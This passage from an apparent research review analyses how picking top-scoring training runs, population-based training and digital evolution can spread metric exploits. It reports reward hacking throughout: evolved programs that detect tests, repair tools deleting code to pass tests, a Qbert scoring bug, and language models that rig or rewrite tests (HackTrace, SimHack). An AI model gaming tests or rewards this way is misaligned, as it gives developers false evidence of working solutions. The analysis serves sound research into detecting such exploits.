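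PBT can also favour an exploit that leads for only part of training and would lose in a ranking at the end. Suppose a crude exploit that always scores 60 appears in round 20, when honest runs score about 30. If trained undisturbed, the honest runs would reach 80 by round 100, so a ranking at the end would pick one of them. Under PBT, the exploit would typically replace every honest run by round 27, when honest runs would still be scoring below 35. The population could then recover only if one of the exploiting workers learned to do the task properly and scored above 60 by doing so.

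PBT can also combine discoveries into strategies that separate runs would rarely find. Suppose an exploit takes two discoveries, and a run has a 5 per cent chance of making the first in the first half of training and, if it succeeds, a 5 per cent chance of making the second in the second half. A separate run then finds the full exploit 0.25 per cent of the time, and at least one of 40 such runs finds it about 10 per cent of the time. If the 40 workers instead copy each other, and the first discovery raises the score, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one worker makes that discovery and it spreads to the rest. All 40 can then look for the second, again with an 87 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, so the population finds the full exploit about 76 per cent of the time.

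Population-based training can exceed the limit for best-of-N, where choosing among 40 runs can make an exploit at most 40 times as common. It doesn't favour exploits that raise the score only at the very end, such as the 300-action glitch, because a worker that has completed half the actions scores no higher than the rest. Honest skills that build on each other benefit in the same way, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

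### Luck, weights and settings

Jaderberg and colleagues give two reasons why PBT helps game-playing agents. First, it adapts the settings during training. Second, when one agent happens to explore the right part of an environment, others soon copy its weights, so the whole population benefits from its "exploration luck".

An agent that stumbles on a scoring bug is lucky in the same sense. The copying step compares only scores, so it doesn't distinguish a bug from a well-hidden goal at the end of a maze. The exploit is part of the weights, so its advantage persists in every copy. By contrast, a worker may score highly because its last ten episodes happened to be easy. Others may copy it, but the advantage disappears at the next evaluation because it didn't come from the weights.

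Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, report that copying the weights of lucky agents can greatly improve performance even if nobody tunes the settings.

The original paper tested this by switching off parts of the method. It trained 20 workers on each of four levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments. In one version workers copied only settings, and in another only weights:

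| Level | No copying | Settings only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Watermaze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |
| Average | 57.5 | 43.4 | 55.3 | 68.4 |

Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that the combination works best and that copying good weights alone brings some improvement. The second claim looks doubtful on these figures, because copying only weights beats no copying on two levels, loses on the other two, and has a slightly lower average. But four levels are too few to settle the matter, and scores like these vary a lot between repeats.

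The effect of population size is clearer. On four Atari games, the paper compares PBT with the same number of workers training separately with random settings. It reports the score of the best worker at the end, averaged over three repeats, so the comparison is effectively between PBT and best-of-N:

| Game | Best of 10 | PBT with 10 | Best of 80 | PBT with 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 1,742 | 1,511 | 2,055 | 3,018 |
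| Gravitar | 3,970 | 4,110 | 4,279 | 5,386 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,635 | 5,509 | 6,506 | 9,001 |
| Enduro | 1,838 | 1,958 | 2,166 | 2,292 |

With ten workers, PBT scores lower than best-of-N on two of the four games. Jaderberg and colleagues explain that a small population soon runs out of variety and gets stuck. With 20 or more workers, PBT scores higher on all four. Going from 10 to 80 separate runs raises the best score by 8 to 18 per cent, while the same increase under PBT raises it by 17 to 100 per cent. PBT is thus a much stronger optimiser of the score than picking the best of the same number of runs, and a developer who worries about best-of-80 has more reason to worry about PBT with 80 workers. However, the comparison uses only game scores and includes no other measure that could reveal whether any agent had found an exploit.

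### Copying rules that slow the spread

Later users of PBT have changed the copying step, mostly to protect variety or avoid copying runs that scored well by chance. These changes also affect how easily an exploit spreads.

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), a system that trains one agent on many tasks at once, used 24 workers and allowed no copying during the first 20 million frames, to prevent very rapid early adaptation that would reduce diversity. After this "burn-in", each worker regularly compares its score with that of another worker chosen at random, and copies that worker only if its score is more than five percentage points higher. The burn-in gives runs that don't game the metric time to overtake a crude exploit. An exploit that is still ahead when the burn-in ends will spread about as fast as under binary tournament, as long as its lead exceeds the five-point margin.

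The margin required for copying also keeps an exploit that works on only one of IMPALA's 30 tasks from causing copying by itself, an effect that Espeholt and colleagues don't discuss. The score averages performance relative to humans across all 30 tasks, with each task capped at 100 per cent. An exploit that takes one task from 0 to 100 per cent therefore adds only 3.3 points, which is below the margin. An exploit that works on two tasks could add 6.7 points and would spread. A genuine breakthrough on one task faces the same barrier, so the rule also slows the spread of good strategies. With PBT, the best agent scored 49.4 per cent on the test tasks, compared with 46.5 per cent for the best agent from an ordinary search over settings.

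In *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks*, a paper on memory in neural networks, Stepleton, Pascanu and colleagues (2018) trained nine agents for 30,000 episodes each before comparing them. Each agent then picked another at random and copied its weights if a t-test showed that the other had done significantly better over the last 3,000 episodes. A t-test checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. The agents kept their own settings, so good weights spread to agents with different settings during training.

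This rule protects against luck but does very little against exploits. The original paper's test used only ten episodes, so two agents' averages had to differ by nearly one standard deviation to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With 3,000 episodes, a difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation is enough. The longer window makes an agent much less likely to copy one that was merely lucky, but it also allows an exploit to spread even when its real advantage is tiny.

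*Sample Factory* (Petrenko, Huang and colleagues, 2020), a system for training game-playing agents quickly on a single machine, required a much larger performance gap before copying. It trained eight agents to play one-on-one matches of the shooting game Doom. Every five million frames, it mutated the settings of the bottom 70 per cent of agents, but replaced an agent's weights with the best agent's only if its own win rate was less than half of the best agent's.

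This condition is hard to meet when agents play each other. Suppose one of the eight finds an exploit, the other seven are evenly matched, and no match ends in a tie. The exploiting agent would have to win about 89 per cent of its matches before the others' win rates fell below half of its own. If it won 80 per cent, it would have a clear lead, but no other agent would copy it. Once an exploit passes the threshold, it can spread to most of the population in a single round, because the losing agents all copy the best agent directly instead of picking at random from a top group.

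### Self-play agents against bot-trained agents

Petrenko and colleagues also tested their agents against opponents the agents had not trained with. They matched the best agent from the self-play population against the best from a population trained against scripted bots, which follow hand-written rules. In 100 matches, the self-play agent won 78, lost 3 and tied 19.

The bot-trained agents had beaten the bots in every match, even at the highest difficulty, averaging 34.7 kills to 3.6. A developer who saw only those results would have had no reason to expect such a heavy defeat. Petrenko and colleagues conclude that the bot-trained agent had overfitted to a single type of opponent. This is plausible, although they don't describe which of the bots' weaknesses it had learned to exploit.

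They also credit population-based training (PBT) with producing more robust agents, but the match can't support that because both populations used PBT. The populations differed in their opponents and in how PBT selected agents. The self-play population was selected by matches won, and the other by number of kills, because its agents soon won every match against the bots and wins no longer distinguished between them. Isolating the effect of copying would require a third population that trained against the same opponents without copying any weights. The result also comes from one agent of each kind, so the 100 matches are strong evidence about those two agents but weak evidence about what would happen if someone repeated the training.

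The Doom experiment illustrates how copying can work against exploits. During training, agents also received points for actions such as picking up a new weapon, so an agent could learn to collect weapons and neglect the fight. But PBT selected agents in the self-play population only by wins. An agent that neglected the fight would lose matches and fall in the ranking, and PBT could then change how much its reward depended on weapons or replace its weights. Copying spreads whatever the selection score favours, so it can remove exploits of the training reward if the selection score can't be exploited in the same way.

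### Greedy choices and later variants

The best-documented weakness of PBT is that it judges runs by their current performance, which can be a poor guide to their later performance. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) show this with the learning rate in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*. Lowering the rate usually improves accuracy at once, but a network learns more in the long run if the rate stays high for much of training. Runs that lower it early score higher, the others copy them, and soon the whole population is learning too slowly. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, networks that followed the schedules PBT found reached an average accuracy of 71.7 per cent, compared with 76.6 per cent for a hand-tuned schedule.

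Like the crude exploit that always scores 60, the low learning rate led only temporarily, but long enough to eliminate strategies that would have done better by the end. Nobody gamed the accuracy measure here, but this result is the closest thing to direct evidence that repeated copying can favour the wrong runs where a single choice at the end might not.

Dalibard and Jaderberg's remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the workers into sub-populations. One selects by current score, as before. The others select by how fast a worker's score improves when a separate process continues training its weights with settings from the next sub-population. This raised accuracy to 76.5 per cent. It might also select against an exploit that gives a quick gain and then levels off. But both criteria use the same score, so an exploit that keeps raising it would do well under either.

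Doulazmi and colleagues trace the problem to how often agents compare scores. Frequent comparisons favour short-term gains, and repeatedly cloning the same few agents reduces diversity. Over long training runs, ordinary population-based training (PBT) can fall behind random search, in which runs never copy each other. Their variant splits 32 agents into four groups. The fastest group compares scores every million steps and the slowest every 50 million, and agents in one group can replace weaker ones in another.

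A fast agent copies both the weights and the settings of a slow agent that outscores it, but a slow agent copies only the weights of a faster one, so that it doesn't inherit short-sighted settings. An exploit is stored in the weights, so it can spread in both directions. If the three faster groups had all adopted it, the slowest group would need three more comparisons to adopt it too, which could take up to 150 million of about a billion training steps. A developer who inspected agents during that time would still find some without the exploit to compare with the rest.

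*Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) notes that no variant of PBT consistently beats the others and that results depend heavily on the interval between comparisons. Its own variant restarts when progress stalls and lengthens the interval each time. At every restart, half of the population gets new random weights, and the other half starts from the best existing weights, shrunk and mixed with noise. The new half restores some of the variety that copying had removed, and those networks might learn the task without exploiting the metric. But they start untrained and compete on the same score with networks that may still carry the exploit.

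Population-based training (PBT) still produces agents with little variety in recent work. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compared three methods that train populations of agents, and PBT's agents behaved the most alike on six of eleven tasks.

None of these papers reports an exploit spreading through a population by copied weights. The reasons to expect it are how the algorithm works and the documented spread of lucky finds and short-sighted settings. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that it is rare, because these experiments mostly measure how far PBT can raise a score, and an exploit that raised it would look like a success. The records needed to check for this often exist already. Espeholt and colleagues traced the ancestry of copied checkpoints to reconstruct their learning curves, and the same records could show which worker first had an exploit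 and which runs without the exploit were replaced by its copies.

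## Exploits reported from digital evolution

Digital evolution is an older family of methods that also copies whatever scores well, and its users have reported many exploits. A program copies data structures that encode candidates, such as robot bodies or pieces of code, and randomly changes some of the copies. It then chooses which candidates to copy next, usually with a *fitness function*, which automatically scores how well each one does. Each round is called a generation. Some researchers instead let self-copying programs compete for processor time or memory, without a fitness function.

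Digital evolution systems use the fitness function as a selection score, but they select among candidates within a run, not among finished runs. Most make no gradient updates, so exploits spread through selection alone. These systems therefore isolate the effect of selection better than the *HackTrace* experiments, where training also strengthened exploits.

Selection in digital evolution is also far stronger than a single choice among runs. In the 1990s, the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims typically kept the best fifth of 300 virtual creatures in each generation, for up to 100 generations. Keeping a fifth provides about 2.3 bits of selection per generation, or up to about 230 bits over 100 generations, compared with 3.6 bits for picking the best of a dozen runs.

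Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, present 32 anecdotes from digital evolution research, where such stories had mostly circulated by word of mouth. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The researchers who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand. Many of the stories describe exploits of a software bug or of a fitness function that failed to capture what the researcher wanted. Others describe unexpectedly good solutions or parallels with biology.

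### Falling, braking and playing dead

Sims wanted creatures that could move across land. He built their bodies from connected blocks, with simple neural networks to drive the joints, and scored them by average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over instead of walking. A tower that topples without sliding moves its centre sideways by half its height, so a tower twice as tall travels twice as far without any coordination. Some creatures also somersaulted to go further. Sims removed the advantage of falling by letting each creature settle before he began measuring its speed.

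Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into towers that didn't move. He then scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some very tall creatures now appeared to jump almost ten times as high as before. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they weren't jumping. Each had a heavy head on a long pole, and it tipped over and swung its foot into the air.

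In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. The score rewarded low stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. If a controller applied an enormous force, its value became too large for the simulator to store and rolled over to zero, so the controller received a perfect score. Feldt had expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately. This made him suspicious. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm and then traced the problem to the simulator.

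Charles Ofria worked with self-copying programs that ran faster if they performed certain tasks. He wanted to study how they coped with frequent mutations while preventing them from getting faster at copying themselves. His system paused at every mutation, ran the mutant alone in a test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and ran faster everywhere else.

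Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the main environment. Programs soon evolved that performed the tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing a single test, but would have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Random mutations had produced some programs that responded to the inputs in this way, and the test deleted their competitors, so none of these programs needed to understand that it was in a test.

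### How researchers noticed

The score did not directly reveal the exploit in any of these cases. Krcah had to watch his creatures to find it, and Feldt investigated because his results looked too good. A high score can also reassure people. Marc Schoenauer's team used evolution to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions, and was delighted with the very high scores until an expert declared the layouts impossible. A search for lens designs doubled the performance of earlier solutions, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

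The collection can include only exploits that somebody recognised, and these are probably cruder than average. A 20-metre lens is obviously wrong, but researchers might never notice an exploit that produces ordinary-looking results, and could publish it as a success.

### How often exploits occur

Lehman and colleagues argue that the diversity of their anecdotes shows how common such surprises are. The anecdotes come from many unrelated systems, which is good evidence that exploits aren't peculiar to one simulator or research group, but little evidence of how often they occur. Ninety anecdotes could come from 900 experiments if 10 per cent produced a surprise, or from 90,000 if 0.1 per cent did.

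The difference between those two exploit rates matters a great deal to a developer who picks the best of five runs. Under the worst-case formula, the highest-scoring run would exploit the metric 41 per cent of the time at the higher rate and 0.5 per cent of the time at the lower one.

A call for surprises attracts reports of experiments that went strangely, so it exaggerates how often surprises happen. Ordinary papers understate it because, as Lehman and colleagues explain, researchers usually fix the bug, repeat the experiment and report only the final version. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they encounter surprises. This would help, but it would still rely on self-reports and miss exploits that nobody noticed.

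The stories also lack a comparison with unselected candidates. Measuring enrichment in Sims's experiment would require knowing how many of the random creatures in the first generation were already tall enough to score well by falling. Sims notes in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* that the creatures in his video came from many independent simulations, and that a section of "bloopers" shows unexpected ways of cheating. The clips don't show what share of simulations ended in cheating.

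A few anecdotes include counts from repeated runs, but these are counts of evolved abilities rather than exploits. In one experiment, a complex logic function evolved in about half of the populations. Better counts of exploits exist for two of the systems in the collection, a program-repair tool and an Atari-playing algorithm.

### Program repairs that pass the tests

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution. It makes random changes to a program and scores each variant by how many tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

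In another experiment, the tests compared each variant's output with correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, after which every variant got a perfect score. An exploit like this makes the ranking meaningless, but selection doesn't favour it because it gives no advantage over competitors. The researchers noticed because many variants suddenly had perfect scores but were still plainly broken.

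Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked how often GenProg's repairs were correct. Its developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. For 37 of those 55, none of the patches gave correct output even on the test inputs. They had passed because some of the test scripts checked only whether the program finished without reporting an error. Of the remaining 18 defects, 2 had a correct patch. GenProg often produced several patches for one defect. Of the 110 patches that gave correct output on the tests, 104 amounted to deleting or skipping part of the program.

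Qi and colleagues then repeated the searches that had produced incorrect patches, using corrected scripts and additional tests, and GenProg found no patches. They suggest that the edits GenProg can make may not include a correct repair for most of these defects, or that its search may be too inefficient to find one.

The later repair systems SPR and Prophet show a similar imbalance. Long and Rinard report in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* that these systems can typically reach at most one correct patch per defect, while incorrect patches that pass every test are usually orders of magnitude more common. All these patches have the same perfect score, so choosing by test results alone will nearly always give an incorrect one.

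In their retrospective *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, GenProg's creators, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), accept that tests specify only part of what a program should do, but argue that deleting code can be a reasonable repair. One GenProg patch removed a faulty check from OpenLDAP, a directory server, which limited the server to 127 types of request tag. OpenLDAP defines only 30, so users would notice no difference.

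The argument is fair for individual patches, but it doesn't change the overall result much. Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the defect in every patch they judged incorrect, so they didn't reject patches merely for differing from a human programmer's solution.

Even these figures give the exploit rate only among patches that had already passed selection. They also cover only patches, which are easy to produce in large numbers, and a training method might yield exploiting runs at a very different rate.

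### The Qbert bug

The Atari case is closer to the question of picking a run, because the researchers trained several networks with the same method. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolutionary algorithm on eight games. In each generation, they made 798 randomly altered copies of a network and had each copy play one game. They then combined the changes in the best 50 copies, giving higher-ranked copies more weight. The top copy received about 8 per cent of the total weight, however large its lead.

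In Qbert, the player hops between the cubes of a pyramid to change their colours and complete each level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues watched trained networks play and report that one learned to complete the first level and then jump around, apparently at random. Because of a bug, the game didn't advance to the second level. Instead, the cubes blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. According to Lehman and colleagues, even Qbert's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know of the bug.

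The team trained three networks with this algorithm and three with their own version of a rival method from OpenAI. The table gives each network's average score over 30 games. Training times assume about 800 processors. Each column ranks the runs separately, so the entries in a row may come from different runs.

| Run | Simple algorithm, 1 hour | Simple algorithm, 5 hours | OpenAI's method, 5 hours |
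|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8,000 | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 6,625 | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| Worst | 5,850 | 5,137 | 4,300 |

One of the three runs was exploiting the bug after five hours, while the scores after one hour show no sign of it. This fits the idea that longer training can raise the exploit rate, but with only three runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the five-hour rate is 0.8 to 91 per cent. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also trained three networks with each of five other settings, but don't report how many found the bug.

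If the team had reported only the best run of each method, the simple algorithm would have appeared 21 times as good as OpenAI's, but the middle-scoring runs differ by a factor of about three. Lehman and colleagues write that the exploit raised the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million, which is an even more selective figure because it comes from the best games of the best run.

The winning network triggered the bug in only 8 of its 30 evaluation games. If scores within each group were similar, its average score and the spread around it imply that it scored roughly 970,000 in those games and only a few thousand in the rest. In the other 22 games, it therefore probably did worse than the middle run, which scored close to 16,673 every time. Ranking the runs by median instead of average score would probably have put the middle run ahead of the one that exploited the bug.

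Another Qbert network repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it, collected points for the kill and never completed the level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't say which run did this, but it may have been the middle one. They write that the player lost a life each time but earned enough points to gain another, which would make the strategy strange but legal. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, call it a known bug in which the game fails to count the lost life, so the two accounts differ on whether the strategy exploits a bug.

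Chrabaszcz and colleagues observe that runs with identical settings often ended with very different scores. They suggest that managing several runs together could be an easy way to improve results, and cite earlier work that gives more resources to promising runs. In Qbert, such a scheme would have favoured the run that exploited the bug as soon as it began to score.

### When the surprise was a better solution

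Selection also keeps surprising solutions that are legitimate. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a set of rules for forwarding one chosen signal out of several, and got a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. They suspected a fault in the fitness calculation, but when they tested the solution on every possible input, it was always correct. It worked because it used the order in which the software evaluated the rules. Its small size had looked as suspicious as Feldt's perfect landings, and only the exhaustive test showed that it was genuine. Most trained systems have far too many possible inputs for such a test.

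Other cases are harder to classify. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients, with a penalty for stepping off it. The organisms couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best one to take one step too many. One run produced an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. This solved that trail perfectly, but a fixed count would fail on a trail of another length. If the researchers had wanted organisms that could follow any trail, the counter would have been an exploit.

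Lehman and colleagues argue that exploits are often simpler than the intended solution, which makes them easier for a random search to find. But the simpler strategy isn't always worse. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved wheeled robots to drive towards a light and expected them to steer smoothly, but many approached it by spinning. Smooth steering required a delicate balance between the two wheels, whereas a very large share of the possible settings produced spinning. The spinning robots also coped better with high motor speeds and small hardware differences, and were less likely to get stuck in corners.

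## Experiments that repeat training with different seeds

The Qbert result came from three runs, too few to tell how often one seed finds an exploit that another misses. Other researchers have repeated training many more times. Most measured only how widely the scores vary, but a few also recorded what each run learned. One group published enough detail to calculate what a developer would have got by keeping the top scorer.

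### How much the seed changes

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained agents on 59 simulated control tasks with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC. They used 100 seeds per task and kept everything else fixed. The 100 scores formed a rough bell curve on some tasks, a lopsided distribution on others, and two clusters on others. Only about 32 per cent of the distributions passed a test for normality. On a task that involves swinging a pendulum upright, 30 per cent of the PPO runs failed.

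If 30 per cent of runs fail, three independent runs will all fail only 2.7 per cent of the time, so it makes sense to train several and keep the top scorer. But a mixture of runs that game the metric and runs that don't would also produce two clusters of scores, and the scores alone don't show whether runs in the upper cluster do the task well or exploit the metric.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Henderson and colleagues (2018) changed only the seed and got learning curves that didn't overlap, and Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found that several published improvements on Atari games vanished or reversed once they accounted for statistical uncertainty. Runs with the same seed can still differ, because common software libraries leave some randomness uncontrolled (*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, 2026). Ordinary supervised learning varies much less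 than reinforcement learning. In Tanaka and Mahmood's supervised learning tests, the middle 90 per cent of runs never spanned more than 5 per cent of the scale.

The results of reinforcement learning on language models also vary by seed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to such training, estimates that confirming a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per method, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. Under the usual conventions for such estimates, this implies a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. If the scores are roughly normal, the best of ten runs of the same method would score nearly 8 points above the average.

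Some of this lead may come from luck in the test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine trained models 20 times each, changing only the random choices made while answering. The standard deviation between repeats was 5 to 15 points, and it was largest on a mathematics test with only 30 problems. A lead that comes from this kind of luck tends to disappear when someone repeats the test.

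Other differences persist because the runs have learned to behave differently. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek. All three copies reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length, but the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with a reward for accuracy, then measured how strongly its behaviour depended on its reasoning. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so the direction of the effect changed with the seed.

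The training recipe evidently determines some traits, while others vary by chance from seed to seed. The effect of keeping the top-scoring run depends on whether exploiting the metric is one of the traits that vary.

### Keeping the best of ten coding models

In the penalised batch from *HackTrace*, only some seeds led to exploits. Jiang and colleagues class two of the ten runs, seeds 7 and 5, as exploiting, and these two scored highest on the visible test.

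Suppose the developer had trained only n of these seeds and kept the one with the best visible score. There are 120 ways to pick three seeds out of ten, and averaging over all of them gives the expected result for n = 3. The developer keeps seed 7 whenever it is in the group, and otherwise keeps seed 5 if it is there. The figures below are a new calculation from Jiang and colleagues' scores, with ties split evenly. The full-test score is the share of problems on which a run passes all the tests.

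| Seeds trained (n) | Winner's visible score (%) | Winner's full-test score (%) | Score gap (points) | Chance that the winner exploits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 | 28.5 | 21.7 | 20 |
| 2 | 62.3 | 30.5 | 31.8 | 38 |
| 3 | 68.1 | 28.0 | 40.1 | 53 |
| 5 | 76.9 | 22.0 | 54.9 | 78 |
| 10 | 91.7 | 6.7 | 85.0 | 100 |

The visible score rises with every extra seed, but the full-test score rises slightly with two seeds and then falls. That slight rise occurs only because a developer with two runs to choose from can usually avoid seed 4, which collapsed during training and solved nothing. Without seed 4, the full-test score falls as soon as a second seed is added, from 31.7 per cent to 30.2.

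The harm depends just as heavily on seed 7. Without it, a random choice among the other nine seeds would score 30.9 per cent on the full tests, compared with 37.1 per cent for the best of three on the visible test and 35.0 per cent for the best of all nine. Selection would then appear to help rather than hurt. With only one run like seed 7 in ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true frequency of such runs is 0.3 to 45 per cent.

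The bottom row describes only this batch. A fresh batch of ten might contain no run like seed 7, or several. If we treat these ten seeds as a sample of what the recipe produces and draw new batches of ten from them with replacement, the winner is an exploiting run 89 per cent of the time. The winners' full-test scores average about 17 per cent, still well below the 28.5 per cent from choosing a run at random.

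Sixty evaluation problems are too few to rank the better runs. A score near 40 per cent has a standard error of about 6 points, so the six seeds that scored between 35 and 45 per cent on the full tests may be equally good. Seed 7 passed all the tests on 4 of the 60 problems, which is much too far below those six seeds for chance to explain the gap.

The last column also depends on the 30-point threshold for exploiting runs, which seed 5 barely exceeds. If seed 5's gap had been two problems smaller, it would have counted as honest, and the chance of an exploiting winner would have been 20 per cent with two seeds, 30 with three and 50 with five. The scores in the other columns would have been nearly the same. However it is classified, seed 5 passed all the tests on 35.0 per cent of problems, more than the average seed.

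### Keeping the middle run

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) trained each combination of settings with three seeds. It chose the combination with the best average learning curve, then kept the run with the middle score rather than the highest, to avoid picking a run whose score had merely spiked.

This rule would have worked well on the penalised batch. Among three of its seeds, the middle scorer is an exploiting run 7 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the top scorer. The middle scorer's expected full-test score is 35.4 per cent, compared with 28.0 per cent for the top scorer. The rule requires no extra test, but it gives up the chance of getting the best honest run.

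Keeping the middle-scoring run of three fails when most runs exploit the metric. In the batch that Jiang and colleagues trained without a penalty, seven of ten runs exploited it. The middle of three runs from that batch would be an exploiting run 82 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a single run picked at random.

### When most seeds behave alike

The batch without a penalty had little to select from, because only its seven exploiting runs fully solved any problem. The run labelled honest solved none. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* notes that some of its own agents may also have seemed honest only because they were too weak to hack anything.

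Keeping the better of two seeds would raise the chance of selecting an exploiting run from 70 to 93 per cent. It would also raise the expected full-test score, but only from 1.2 to 1.6 per cent, by avoiding the collapsed runs.

Exploits were nearly absent in another experiment by Jiang and colleagues. They trained a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on contest problems with a strong penalty for cheating, and had another language model check the passing solutions for shortcuts. Across ten seeds, the model passed the visible tests on 0 to 40 per cent of problems, and almost all of those passes were honest. The average seed had honest passes on 24 per cent of problems and the top scorer on 40 per cent, so choosing by visible score would have selected a run with more honest passes than average. An honest pass here means only that the checker found no shortcut, and some of these solutions failed the hidden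 tests.

A weaker penalty gave mixed results. In one setting, the visible tests for some training problems contained wrong answers, so only a cheating solution could pass them. Across six seeds trained for 260 to 360 steps, an average of 51 per cent of passing solutions cheated, with a confidence interval of 18 to 84 per cent. The wide interval suggests that some seeds cheated almost every time and others hardly ever, although the paper doesn't give figures for each seed. Ranking the seeds by training reward would probably have favoured those that cheated, since they could pass the problems with wrong tests.

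These cases fit the worst-case formula. If runs that exploit the metric always outscore those that don't, and the developer keeps the best of ten, selection adds about 9 percentage points to an exploit rate of 1 per cent, 69 points to a rate of 20 per cent and 30 points to a rate of 70 per cent. It adds nothing when the rate is 0 or 100 per cent. With a hundred runs, the increase is largest at a rate of around 5 per cent.

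A penalty that only partly works can make the choice of run matter more. In Jiang and colleagues' first experiment, the penalty reduced the number of exploiting runs from seven in ten to two in ten, which is close to the rate at which picking the top scorer favours exploits most. The penalty was still worthwhile, because the top scorer with it passed all the tests on 6.7 per cent of problems, compared with 1.7 per cent for the top scorers without it. A developer who picked a run at random would have gained far more from the penalty.

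### When runs start to exploit

How many seeds exploit a metric also depends on when training stops. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) records 325 training runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters learned to solve LeetCode programming problems. In 305 of these runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the answer but didn't show the function. The model could earn full reward by writing its own, easier version. These 305 runs covered 31 settings, which differed in model size, learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts at each. In the other 20 runs, ten for each model size, the model could see example tests and write their expected answers directly into its code.

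Deng and colleagues define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers exploit the loophole. They found that onset varied between repeated runs with identical settings. They don't state how many of the 325 runs reached onset, but a check on their forecasting method gives some indication.

One experiment used ten seeds of the larger model in each of eight settings. The ten runs were repeatedly split at random into two groups of five, and the median onset of exploitation in one group was used to predict the median in the other. The average error was 24 per cent. In seven of the settings it ranged from 9 to 45 per cent, so even the median of five runs was often a poor guide to when five more would start to exploit.

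In the eighth setting, which had a learning rate less than half that of the others, the error was exactly zero. Deng and colleagues record the final training step when a run never reaches onset, so the most likely explanation is that none of these ten runs reached it. The lower learning rate may have made this one of the recipes where exploits are absent, at least for the length of training they used.

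Where onset does vary, exploits are absent early in training, then appear in some runs and perhaps eventually in all of them. Suppose ten runs reach onset at steps 110, 120 and so on up to 200. If training ends at step 105, none of them has reached it, and by step 200 all of them have. If it ends at step 125, two have, and a developer who ranks the runs by reward may well pick one of those two. A typical run reaches onset at about step 155, but a developer who keeps the top scorer risks picking an exploiting run from step 110, when the first run reaches onset.

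Deng and colleagues use the 20th percentile of onset times as a cautious estimate of how long training can safely continue, because 80 per cent of runs start exploiting the metric later than that. This is reasonable for a single run. But if a fifth of runs have started exploiting the metric and these score highest, the best of ten runs will be an exploiting run 89 per cent of the time. If only about 7 per cent have started, the chance is still about half.

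This assumes that runs that exploit the loophole outscore the others, which is plausible given the reward. An answer earns 3 points if it passes either the real tests or the weaker check that the loophole exposes, plus half a point if the code compiles. Hacking a problem earns the same reward as solving it, so a run that hacks the problems it can't solve should score higher.

Repeating the *HackTrace* calculation would require each run's final reward and its pass rate on the real tests. Deng and colleagues logged rewards and labelled each answer at every step, but they don't report scores for individual runs and have so far only announced plans to release the data. The data cover ten seeds in each of several settings, so they could show whether seed 7 was a fluke. Onset times alone wouldn't be enough, because Deng and colleagues count even a correct solution as a hack if it comes with a rigged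 test, so a run past onset may still be solving many problems.

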